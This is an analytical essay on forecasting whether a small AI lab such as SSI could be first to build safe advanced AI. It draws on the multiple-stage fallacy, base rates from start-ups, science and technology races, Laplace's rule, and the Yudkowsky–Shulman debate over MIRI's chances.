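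In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen estimated the chance of a singularity by multiplying three probabilities: that people build human-level AI within 100 years, that it then rapidly improves itself, and that this transforms the world. A commenter objected that anyone could lower the answer by adding steps, such as people letting the AI operate freely. Nielsen replied that dividing a step correctly doesn't change the answer, because the parts must multiply back to the original. If a sceptic adds four steps between building such machines and letting them run freely, and gives each 50%, the sceptic is claiming an almost 94% chance that the machines, once built, stay locked up. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long, so the 50% figures must be too low.

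The same check works for a small lab. Someone might split P(first) into five steps (raising the money, hiring the staff, making a discovery, keeping it secret and training the system) and give each a 30% chance, which makes the product 0.24%. Before accepting that figure, the forecaster should multiply some of the steps separately. The first two imply a 9% chance that the lab raises enough money and hires enough people, which is far too low if the lab has already done both.

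The three-factor formula covers every route to event (a), since each one requires that somebody builds advanced AI, that the lab is first and that the AI is safe. A longer list of steps can easily exclude some routes. For example, a lab that cannot afford to train a system from scratch might adapt one whose design is public, and a lab that fails to keep its discovery secret might still be first if its rivals ignore it. The second commenter's calculation in 2010 had this weakness, because it included only the route in which Yudkowsky assembled a team of supergeniuses.

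Supporters can make the opposite mistake, the subject of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If they list ten ways a lab might win, give each a 5% chance, and treat them as independent, they get a 40% chance that at least one works. Supporters of five rival small labs could each reach 40% this way, for an impossible total of 200%.

### When the factors move together

Suppose there are two equally likely ways people could reach advanced AI. In an "insight" world, success depends mostly on a few clever ideas. A small lab has a 10% chance of being first, and if it is first, its AI has a 50% chance of being safe, because the lab understands what it has built. In a "scale" world, success depends mostly on the number of computers. The lab has a 0.1% chance of being first, and if it is first, its AI has only a 10% chance of being safe.

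| | P(first) | Chance of safe AI if first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight world | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Scale world | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average | 5.05% | 30% | 2.5% |

Assuming that somebody builds advanced AI, the lab's chance of being first with a safe AI is the average of 5% and 0.01%, or 2.5%. A forecaster who multiplies the lab's average chance of being first, 5.05%, by the average chance that its AI would be safe, 30%, gets 1.5%. The mistake is to use 30% as P(safe | first), because it gives the two worlds equal weight, and they are not equally likely once the lab has been first. In 2,000 futures, 1,000 of each kind, the lab is first 100 times in the insight world and once in the scale world. Since 100 of those 101 cases are in the insight world, P(safe | first) is 49.6%, and multiplying that by 5.05% gives 2.5%.

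This example lets anyone check Yudkowsky's point about Silver. Learning that the lab has won should raise the probability of an insight world from 50% to 99%, but few people would raise their estimate that much just by imagining the victory.

Multiplying the averages can also give an answer that is too high. Suppose instead that in one world a lab can win by rushing, and it has a 10% chance of being first and, if it is first, a 10% chance of building safe AI. In the other world, rushing does not help, and those chances are 0.1% and 50%. The averages are the same as before, so multiplying them still gives 1.5%, but the true answer is 0.5%. Anyone who multiplies separate averages therefore needs to know whether the things that help a lab win also make its AI safer.

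Forecasters can avoid the problem by describing two or three worlds and multiplying the probabilities of all the steps within each world before averaging the results. They still have to choose the worlds and their probabilities, but this method makes the most important assumption explicit, in this case the even odds on the insight world.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Most people who estimate P(first) would admit to being very unsure of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. The median, or middle value, is 1%, but the mean is 3.7%. In 3,000 races, with 1,000 at each probability, the lab would win an average of 1, 10 and 100 respectively, or 111 in total, which is 3.7% of the races.

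For a bet on a single race, the forecaster should use the mean. An investor who would need a payoff of 100 times the price to break even at 1% needs only 27 times at 3.7%. But 100 of the 111 victories come from the highest of the three values, so the mean depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thinks that value is. If the 10% value has one chance in ten of being right, and the other two are equally likely, the mean falls to 1.5% while the median stays at 1%.

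People have long asked for ranges of this kind. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong contributor asked the Singularity Institute for the probability distributions that led it to make Friendly AI its top priority, and for the reasoning behind them. In reply, one commenter predicted that a formal version of the argument would produce a distribution so broad that it would support hardly any confident conclusions.

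Nielsen showed how widely the result can vary. He thought a reasonable person could put the chance of human-level AI within 100 years anywhere from 10% to 90%. He gave the same range for rapid self-improvement if such AI existed, and 20% to 90% for a transformed world if it improved itself. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 73%. Using narrower ranges for people with more moderate views, he got about 1% to 50%. He concluded that nobody could dismiss the singularity without a strong argument. A commenter who worked on AGI thought the figures were so uncertain that the real range might be 0.0001% to 99%.

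The low end of such a range combines the lowest probabilities for all three steps, and the high end combines the highest. All three probabilities are unlikely to be at the bottom of their ranges together if a person's doubts about the steps are unrelated, but this is much more likely if the doubts come from one general belief, such as that intelligence is harder to build than it looks. The ends therefore reasonably describe a thorough sceptic and a thorough enthusiast, but they exaggerate the uncertainty of someone who judges each step separately.

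For a small lab today, a forecaster might choose 70% to 95% for advanced AI being built by 2040, 0.1% to 10% for P(first), and 10% to 70% for P(safe | first). The product runs from 0.007% to 6.7%, a 950-fold range. P(first) contributes a factor of 100, P(safe | first) a factor of 7, and the arrival of advanced AI only about 1.4. In 2010, people could easily disagree by a factor of 80 about whether AI would arrive at all, as the commenter's 1% and 80% show. A forecaster today can narrow the range more by studying P(first) than by studying whether advanced AI will arrive.

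Froolow, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, made the stronger claim that ignoring ranges had led people to overestimate the danger from AI. Froolow asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps that lead from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe in which it escapes human control. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Froolow then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, around one in 20 was 50% or more, and the headline estimate was 1.6%.

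Low answers have so much influence because high ones cannot cancel them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%. Adding a sixth step cannot raise that result, even if the step is certain, because no probability can exceed 100%. Likewise, a single very low answer for P(first) would make the estimate of a small lab's success tiny.

But most of the fall to 1.6% came from the choice of average. Froolow used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small values much more influence than the ordinary mean does. Replies to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave the ordinary mean of the same results as 9.65%, and argued that this was the figure to bet on. One commenter imagined a game in which your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance is 25%, so playing is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of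 the odds gives a chance of about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly decline to play.

Even the drop from 18.7% to 9.65% does not show that uncertainty makes a catastrophe less likely. When the steps are independent, multiplying their means gives the same result as averaging the products, however wide the ranges are. The 18.7% was higher because Froolow also used the geometric mean of the odds to find the typical answer to each question, and for these answers that average was above the ordinary mean.

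Froolow acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It might combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, producing a set of beliefs that nobody held. Another critic said that surveys make the multiple stage fallacy worse. According to this critic, some people will always answer 50% because anything else feels overconfident, or will forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

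To illustrate how correlation affects a range, let P(first) be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and let P(safe | first) be 10%, 30% or 50%. The table gives the nine products, again assuming that somebody builds advanced AI.

| | P(safe \| first) = 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(first) = 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| P(first) = 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| P(first) = 10% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.1%. A sceptic could truthfully say that the lab's chance is probably no more than 0.3%, while a supporter with the same beliefs uses 1.1% as the probability when betting. If the low values always occur together, as do the middle values and the high values, the only possible results are 0.01%, 0.3% and 5%. The median is still 0.3%, but the mean rises to 1.8%.

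Froolow cared more about the spread than about which average to use, and in the discussion compared the problem to buying a house that might have faulty wiring. The risk of fire is 50% a year if a bad electrician did the work and 1% otherwise. An average of 10% is the right figure for a bet, but the owner should replace the wiring if the risk is 50% and can leave it alone if the risk is 1%, so it makes sense to find out who the electrician was. A donor or job seeker considering a small lab is in a similar position. In the example of the insight and scale worlds, the estimate is 2.5%, but finding out which world is real would change it to 5% or 0.01%.

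## How often do small, ambitious groups win?

A forecaster who distrusts multiplying guessed probabilities together can start from what happened to other small groups. The records of start-ups, small scientific teams, and races between rival technology projects are all relevant to a small AI lab.

### Start-ups

SSI is funded by venture capital, the money that specialised investors put into young companies. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies funded this way, most of whom started between 1986 and 2000. It counted a company as successful if it had gone public or filed to do so by December 2007. The table gives the paper's predicted success rates, adjusted for factors such as industry, year, location and investors' experience. The second column counts each founder separately, and the third counts each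 company once.

| Founder's record | By founder | By company |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% | 30.7% |
| Failed before | 21.8% | 21.3% |
| First venture | 20.9% | 17.1% |

People often quote 18% for first-time founders. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, which strategy+business reported.

A past failure made little difference to a founder's chances, while a past success raised them by a little under half. If the same ratio held for a lab with a 1% chance of being first, having a founder who had succeeded before would raise that chance to about 1.5%. The ratio could be larger for rarer kinds of success, but these data give no reason to think that a good founder makes a very unlikely success likely. Some of the advantage may not come from skill. Gompers and colleagues point out that engineers, customers and lenders prefer to deal with someone who has succeeded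 before, which makes a second success easier even for a founder who was only lucky the first time.

The year of founding mattered more than the founder's track record. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985.

There are two reasons not to apply these rates directly to AI. First, the sample includes only companies that had already raised venture capital, so it would have excluded the Singularity Institute, a charity. Second, hundreds of the companies went public, but only one lab can be the first to build safe AI.

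Being first to build safe AI is like being the best investment in a venture fund. Imagine a fund that puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Sixty-five return nothing, 30 return the $1 million, four return $10 million each and one returns $100 million. The fund makes a 70% profit, but 95 of its companies made none, and one company returned well over half the money. (The figures are invented, but venture investors do expect a few winners to make up for many losers.) The fund's profit matters to its investors, but someone about to join one of the companies can infer very little from it about that company's chances.

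### Small teams in science

Supporters of small labs can cite a well-known finding that small teams produce more original science than large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million.

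They used a disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite. If a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors should cite it and ignore its references. If it extends that work, they should cite both. The index is

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. It runs from −1 to 1. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared scientists with themselves, in larger and smaller teams.

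Even if the result is correct, engineering and computing, the fields most relevant to AI, were consistent exceptions. This may be because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals.

The index also unfairly lowers the scores of papers with long reference lists. A paper with F = 10, B = 5 and R = 85 scores 0.05. If it had twice as many references but the same influence, some of the papers that cite it would happen to cite one of the extra references too, and many more papers would cite its references but not the paper itself. If that made F = 8, B = 7 and R = 170, the score would drop to about 0.005. Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores whether or not their work is less original.

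Critics and defenders have argued over how much of the finding survives:

- Petersen and colleagues, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), analysed 7.8 million articles. Once they allowed for the problem, disruption rose with team size, though by so little that they thought it irrelevant to policy.
- Defenders of the original finding replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) that this depended on counting only five years of citations. Over longer periods, the small teams' advantage came back.
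- Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis in every version they considered reasonable. Small teams kept an advantage, but it was so slight that they doubted it had any practical importance.
- Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, deleted references at random until large and small teams had reference lists of similar length. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty.

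The last result largely answers the defenders' point about longer periods. Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranks prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones at least 94% of the time, while the old index sometimes does worse than chance. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because papers cited far more than their references score well on the new index and celebrated papers are cited a lot, so the index may partly be measuring fame.

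I don't expect this dispute to settle much about AI labs, and a forecaster should avoid using either side of it. Nobel Prize-winning papers in Huang and Xie's data had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers. A lab with 30 researchers and a company with 3,000 would both fall into their largest category.

James Evans, who co-wrote the original paper, recommended in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders back many small, separate efforts, as a venture capitalist would, because most of them will fail. That can be good advice even if each effort is very unlikely to succeed. If 1,000 independent groups each have a 0.1% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

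### Races between rivals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, and how far behind the loser was. The median gap was 20 months. The longest was 60 months, for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. The gap was 49 months for the atomic bomb and one month for the first human in space.

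In all six races on the list, both competitors were superpowers. No small group took part, so the list isn't evidence that small projects don't win races of this importance, though people sometimes cite it that way. It is better evidence about how long a leader stays ahead before a follower catches up, but even there, spies often helped the followers.

KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, includes Paul Christiano's more direct argument against small groups. A small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else put together, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. Say a lab does 1% as much research as its rivals and finds a method that makes it ten times as productive. It now does 10% as much, and the rivals have started looking for the method. Christiano thought that a team with a billion-dollar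 budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world. A lab needs a much smaller gain to be first, since it only has to finish before its nearest rival. Bostrom allowed that a small team might do this by supplying the last few ideas, if most of the necessary ones were already public.

The Wright brothers beat a better-funded rival to powered flight. They made bicycles in Ohio and spent about $1,000 of their own money on the aeroplane they flew on 17 December 1903. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department, but his machine had fallen into the Potomac nine days earlier. The brothers learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders and testing model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. These experiments were cheap, so they could try many designs despite having less money than Langley.

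The race to sequence the human genome had a less clear result. Celera, a private company, entered in 1998 with perhaps a tenth of the budget of the public project, which had begun eight years earlier. In June 2000 the leaders of both announced draft sequences together at the White House. Celera had a faster method, but it also used the public project's data, which anyone could download. Celera did remarkably well for its size, though it didn't quite win, and it would have had a harder time against a rival that kept its results secret.

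### The groups nobody remembers

Cases like the Wrights are easy to find, which makes them poor evidence of how often small groups succeed. Otto Lilienthal died after a glider crash in 1896. Percy Pilcher died after another in 1899, having built a powered machine that he never flew. Both worked on the same problem on a small scale, but far fewer people know their names. Judging everyone who tried by the ones who succeeded is called survivorship bias.

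Counting past winners can make a small group's chances look much better than they are. Suppose that 200 small groups and four large ones attempt each of a series of difficult problems, and that a small group wins half the time. Each small group then has a 0.25% chance of solving a given problem first, and each large one has a 12.5% chance, which is 50 times as high. Someone reading a history of these problems would still see many small winners, and might conclude that size doesn't matter. To estimate one small group's chance from the share of breakthroughs made by small groups, you also have to know how many small groups tried, which hardly anyone records.

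Even careful data contain some of this bias. Gompers and colleagues found that 37% of founders who later started a second company had succeeded with their first, compared with 24% of those who started only one. Investors are presumably more willing to back a founder who has already succeeded, so anyone who looked only at experienced founders would overestimate how often first ventures succeed. The researchers also suspected that they had found more information about the companies that did well.

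The races people remember are also unusual. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the nuclear race is famous partly because a country either has the bomb or does not. Cars and computers had no comparable moment when somebody won.

### One lab, three base rates

Even with complete records, a forecaster would have to decide which ones apply to SSI. SSI is a venture-backed company with a famous founder, one of many new AI labs, and an attempt at a scientific breakthrough. Each of these descriptions gives a different base rate.

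| Reference class | What counts as success | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed companies with a previously successful founder | Going public, or filing to | 31% |
| New independent AI labs | Being first to build advanced AI | At most 3.4% |
| Scientific papers | Appearing on one of six lists of celebrated papers | 0.003% |

The first figure comes from Gompers and colleagues. The second divides the whole probability equally among the 29 new labs that Singh counted, which gives each lab one chance in 29. The third is one in 32,000, because Huang and Xie's set of about 47 million papers included 1,469 celebrated ones. The highest rate is about 10,000 times the lowest.

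All three estimates are less firm than they look. Gompers and colleagues count founders as successful only if their earlier company went public or filed to do so, so whether Ilya Sutskever qualifies depends on whether OpenAI does. If he doesn't, the 31% becomes 21%. The 3.4% assumes that one of the new labs is certain to beat the frontier labs. If the chance of that is 20%, the estimate falls to 0.7%. The one in 32,000 chance applies to a single paper. A laboratory that writes 100 papers, each with an independent chance of that size, has a 0.3% chance of producing at least one celebrated paper.

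The average of the three rates is 11%, but it comes almost entirely from the class in which success is easiest. It is better to choose the class with the right kind of success. Many companies can go public and many papers can be celebrated in the same year, but the new AI labs are competing for one first place. I think that makes the labs the best starting point of the three, even though their rate is partly an assumption because none of them has yet won or lost. The other two classes can still help with adjustments, such as how much to add for a founder's record. How far a lab's merits should move the estimate away from any base rate is a separate dispute.

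### Learning from zero successes

No organisation has built safe advanced AI, so the most obvious reference class, organisations that have tried, contains no successes. A base rate of zero can't be right, since it would have ruled out every invention before it was made. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way to avoid this, the rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

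(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule follows from treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After n failures, each possible rate p keeps a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

If all 29 new labs count as failures, the rule gives the next lab a 1 in 31 chance of success, or 3.2%. This is close to the 3.4% in the table only because both figures come from dividing by nearly the same number. The calculation behind the 3.2% also has several faults.

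The answer depends on what counts as an attempt. If each year of a lab's work is an attempt, and those labs and their predecessors have together worked for 150 years, the chance for one lab is 0.7% in one more year and 8.5% over the 14 years to the end of 2040.

The rule also treats attempts as independent, although only one lab can be first. If each of the 29 labs has a 3.2% chance, their combined chance is 94%, which leaves 6% for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and everyone else. With 1,000 small labs, the same reasoning would leave the large companies 0.2%.

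The estimate also depends on the imaginary attempts a forecaster starts with. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives the first lab a 50% chance, which few people would accept for a problem this hard. A forecaster who starts instead with one imaginary success in 1,000 attempts gets 0.1% before counting the 29 failures and 0.097% afterwards, so nearly all of that estimate comes from the starting assumption.

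Twenty-nine real failures could be evidence against high success rates. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 29 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. At 1% they would happen about 75% of the time, and at one in a billion almost always. So a record like this is decent evidence against 10%, but it hardly helps distinguish 1% from one in a billion, the range people argued over when discussing the Singularity Institute.

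The 29 labs should not be counted as failures, however, because most are still working. The frontier labs have not succeeded either. The absence of advanced AI so far is evidence about how hard it is to build, not about P(first). There are no results to count for P(first) yet, and without any, Laplace's rule gives every lab, including SSI, a 50% chance, which cannot be right for more than two of them.

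## What could show that one organisation is an exception?

Supporters of a small lab rarely deny that most small labs lose, but they argue that theirs is unusual. Good evidence of that can justify an estimate well above the base rate. The size of the increase depends on how much more common the evidence is among winners than among losers. Suppose a lab starts with a 1% chance of being first. If winners are ten times as likely as losers to have a certain kind of founder, and this lab has one, its chance rises to about 9%. Raising it to 50% would take evidence that is 99 times as common among winners as among losers.

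The 2013 LessWrong discussion of MIRI's "medium" probability of success soon turned to whether MIRI had evidence that strong and how anyone should estimate the chance of an extraordinary achievement.

### Yudkowsky's case and the replies

Yudkowsky was optimistic mainly because almost nobody else was doing the work, so an extra researcher could make more difference than in a crowded field. As far as he could see, only MIRI was running workshops on questions such as how a program that rewrites itself can keep its original goals. If this were an ordinary mathematical problem, he asked, why would anyone doubt that paying researchers to work on it would bring progress? He suspected that people expected failure because the problem was important, although importance does not make a problem hard.

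The contributor who had started the discussion accepted that MIRI would make progress but doubted that it would succeed. Being 80% of the way to a safe design would be no use if a rival finished an unsafe one first, and the rival's task was easier. Another commenter pointed out that practical results usually arrive before the theory that would make them safe. For example, the world's economy depends on encryption that nobody has proved secure. Someone had only recently produced a provably correct C compiler (a program that translates C source code into machine instructions), and that was a small problem compared with Friendly AI.

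Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to think that an extra researcher would add a lot, but a weaker reason to expect success, because plenty of people were working on AI itself. Doubling the size of a tiny field might double its chance of success, but that could mean an increase from only 0.1% to 0.2%.

His other argument was that base rates would rule out things that have happened. He said he did not know how to estimate the chance of a feat like building Friendly AI, but he knew of no even-handed way to call it impossible without also ruling out Apple, Google and several unlikely things he had done himself. One was writing a hugely popular Harry Potter fan fiction and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought it best to work on the problem, watch for opportunities, and estimate the probability after succeeding. He also disliked the question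 because any high answer would make him look arrogant.

Carl Shulman, the MIRI researcher who had doubted that MIRI's own effect would be large, replied that base rates would not have ruled out Apple. Someone who combined start-up statistics with the founders' characteristics and the opinions of leading investors would have given it a fair chance of doing well, and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. If 2,000 young companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, about two of them should become enormous, and Yudkowsky had chosen his examples already knowing which ones had. Someone who uses base rates can also have high expectations of particular people. One sceptic who knew Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook existed already thought he had more potential as an entrepreneur than anyone else the sceptic knew.

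Shulman was less impressed than Yudkowsky by the fan fiction. Yudkowsky had tried several ways to reach talented people, including a book and a set of written exercises, and most had failed. Earlier projects, such as the Flare programming language and a plan to sell commercial software, had failed too. Shulman also asked when Yudkowsky had predicted the story's success, since he did not remember hearing such claims before it became popular. Another participant said that a surprising success should raise expectations for tasks of similar difficulty that use similar skills, but should raise them much less for a far harder task in a different field.

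Yudkowsky complained that nobody would ever give him credit on these terms. However many unlikely things he did, the next person he met would say they had heard of him only because he had done them. People who discover someone through a success have to allow for survivorship bias, but Shulman had followed Yudkowsky's work for years and could count his failures as well.

### "Heroic epistemology"

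Yudkowsky called his approach to forming beliefs "heroic epistemology", but when people asked him to define it, he said that "antiantiheroic" might be a better word. He meant that an accurate way of forming beliefs contains no rule against thinking you can do something just because most people in your reference class could not. He considered it a mistake to spend much time on whether he was exceptional. People who keep working on the hardest part of a problem learn more about it, and can then use opportunities that nobody could have foreseen.

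Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, worried that Yudkowsky was defending his own course of action with a theory of evidence that he had invented and few others had examined or even understood. Dai argued that most new ideas are wrong, so Yudkowsky should be especially suspicious of this one. Yudkowsky answered that he was a reactionary and that using reference classes was the new idea. One reply was that inside views usually make people overconfident, and that a typical MIRI donor did not have much of an inside view anyway.

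That reply is hard to answer. Yudkowsky's advice may be good for a researcher deciding what to work on, but a donor learns nothing about the problem by giving money. Yudkowsky suggested that donors could ask which group was most likely to help without estimating a probability for any of them. This works for choosing between two groups with the same aim, but less well for the donors Shulman had just met in England, who were also considering a fund that would save their money until better opportunities came along.

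### How much is a founder's confidence worth?

Shulman said that overconfidence was common among entrepreneurs, including successful ones. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most by starting a firm. On average, they gave their own business an 8.1 in 10 chance of succeeding and "any business like yours" a 5.9 in 10 chance. A third rated their own chances at ten out of ten. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

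Some owners surely had better prospects than their competitors, but nearly 3,000 of them are unlikely to have been that much better on average. Their confidence also had very little to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital, which together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves.

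Nearly half of the businesses were shops, and the survey measured confidence but did not track who later succeeded, so it can't show exactly how much to discount an AI researcher's estimate. But if poorly prepared founders are as confident as well-prepared ones, a founder's confidence should barely change anyone else's estimate.

Confidence is even less informative because it can help motivate the person who has it. Anna Salamon, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, recalled him saying that it would be hard to do top-quality research on Friendly AI while giving it a 1% chance of success. Yudkowsky strongly denied that he would ever choose to believe something false to stay motivated. Salamon agreed that he had never endorsed this, but said that she and others had sometimes suspected him of avoiding the subject. She had been reluctant to press him for fear of disturbing his motivation. An organisation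 whose staff hesitate to ask about its odds of success will probably estimate them badly, even if everyone in it is honest.

### Seven opinions that lean the same way

Shulman's strongest point was about a pattern in Yudkowsky's opinions. MIRI's chance of success depended on the answers to many separate questions, and he named seven:

- how hard it is to build advanced AI;
- how hard it is to make it safe;
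- how competent other AI researchers and governments are;
- how productive a small MIRI team would be;
- how productive the rest of the world would be;
- whether there would be signs that advanced AI was close;
- how people would react to those signs.

Other people who had thought about these questions tended to find that only some answers favoured MIRI, while Yudkowsky's answers consistently implied that MIRI mattered more than others thought.

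None of the opinions has to be extreme for their combined effect to be huge. If each of the seven makes success three times as likely as a typical expert's opinion would, together they multiply the estimate by about 2,200, which turns one chance in 20,000 into 11%. Two people can therefore find each other's opinion on each question reasonable and still differ by a factor of thousands over a small organisation's chances.

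If the questions were unrelated, and a person's errors were as likely to go one way as the other, all seven errors would favour MIRI only one time in 128. Shulman accepted that some of the questions were connected. For instance, someone who thinks most AI researchers are careless will probably also expect them to ignore warning signs. That makes the pattern less surprising, but he still thought it was too much of a coincidence.

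A founder's estimate can be too high even if the founder is neither vain nor dishonest. If 128 people form their opinions with errors of this kind, about one of them will err in favour of a project like MIRI on all seven questions, and that person is the most likely to found one. The errors that make the founder's estimate too high are also part of the reason that this person, and not one of the other 127, is running the organisation.

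Shulman acknowledged that the sceptics could be biased too, since he, Paul Christiano, Nick Bostrom and the experts who answer surveys might all prefer conclusions that sound normal and respectable. He also said that if he adopted Yudkowsky's opinions on everything except MIRI's productivity, the gap between their estimates would be much smaller. So a large part of their dispute about whether MIRI was exceptional came from disagreements about the world outside MIRI.

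### What would have changed the sceptics' minds?

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that sceptics never said in advance what would prove them wrong. They called his plans impossible, and when he did something unlikely, they said it had been predictable or a fluke. He asked Shulman to name the least impressive thing MIRI could do that would show Shulman's way of estimating was mistaken.

Shulman said that he couldn't choose a precise threshold without knowing what MIRI would attempt, and offered to pick from a list of its plans for the next one, three and five years. He also gave several examples of evidence that would move him:

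- Independent AI experts, without knowing whose work they were reading if possible, judge MIRI's workshops to be many times more productive than comparable or better-qualified researchers.
- A small MIRI team makes two advances as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a way of representing causes and probabilities that had a large influence on AI.
- Successful AI researchers attend the workshops and regularly report that the group is orders of magnitude more productive than others.
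- Yudkowsky does exceptionally well at predicting technology and world events in DAGGRE, a public forecasting project.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of these tests. He considered academics poor judges of any idea that lacked overwhelming evidence, and thought that MIRI should not publish advances as large as Pearl's. He might enter the forecasting project if people promised large donations in writing, but he expected the next group of sceptics to dismiss a good result. Each of these reasons has some force, but a donor who accepts all of them has very little evidence left.

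He did mention a test he had taken, in which he got nine of ten answers right after giving each a 90% chance. A well-calibrated person gets exactly nine right 39% of the time. Someone whose "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time gets exactly nine right 12% of the time. The result roughly triples the odds that he was well calibrated rather than overconfident by that much, at least on quiz questions.

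Yudkowsky also asked why Shulman wanted two great advances when one would already be astonishing. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that MIRI's team is exceptional, that an exceptional team has a 50% chance of making each advance, and that an ordinary team has a 1% chance. One advance raises the chance that the team is exceptional almost fifty-fold, to 4.8%, so the sceptic would still think the team is probably ordinary. A second advance raises it to 71%. Shulman also said that even researchers as productive as Einstein or John von Neumann would not have a high probability of building Friendly AI.

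MIRI later came close to the kind of test he wanted. In 2015 Soares, its executive director, listed five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, soon developed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares counted this as serious progress on two of the problems, and perhaps a third. The result is real evidence of ability, because Soares named the goal beforehand and the team reached it early. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside MIRI had chosen the goal and judged the result.

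### What became of Quixey?

Yudkowsky cited Quixey, a mobile search start-up, as a surprise that had changed his mind. The company wanted to make linking within apps as easy as linking between websites, and he had thought it was doomed because the idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, had said it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. By 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, so he considered it settled that Vassar had been right.

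For a while Quixey did even better. According to Axios' *Behind the fall of Quixey* (2017), the company raised $50 million in October 2013 at a valuation of around $130 million, and by March 2015 investors reportedly valued it at $540 million. But its technology was late, and it quarrelled with Alibaba, its lead investor and its partner in a $100 million contract. The board replaced Kagan as chief executive in April 2016. Alibaba blocked a rescue investment early in 2017, and Quixey closed, having raised more than $130 million in total.

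Yudkowsky was right that Quixey had beaten his expectations, but wrong to regard Vassar's prediction as settled. He had counted raising money, a step towards success, as success itself. Anyone who treats SSI's $32 billion valuation as evidence that it is winning makes the same mistake.

The example was weak evidence even before the company failed, because its strength depended on how many founders Vassar had praised. Shulman remembered him saying similar things about a number of people and projects, most of which did not do as well as Quixey. Yudkowsky could recall only one other person. If each founder Vassar praised had a 20% chance of doing as well as Quixey had by 2013, the chance that at least one would do so is 36% with two founders and 89% with ten. A written list of Vassar's predictions would have shown how many founders he had praised.

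### Tests that an outsider can apply

A year earlier, Karnofsky had raised technical objections to the institute's plan and had also judged the institute by ordinary signs of competence. Muehlhauser, its executive director, answered him point by point.

| Test | What Karnofsky found | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear arguments | The institute had published a great deal without clearly answering his main objections | Partly true, but clear answers to hundreds of possible objections take time and money |
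| Impressive endorsements | Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but he had seen neither endorse its specific views | Generally true, because it had not tried very hard to get them; the leading AI textbook did discuss its ideas |
| Feedback loops | It had passed up chances to test itself, for example by inventing something with commercial value | Commercial work would distract it, and a 30-year forecast cannot give quick feedback |
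| Achievements | Too few for people who seemed to believe they were unusually rational | Staff had often overrated their own rationality, which in any case predicts success only weakly |
| Activities that match the goal | Staff seemed to spend most of their time on other things, such as blog posts and rationality training | It first had to attract enough money and talent to form a research team |

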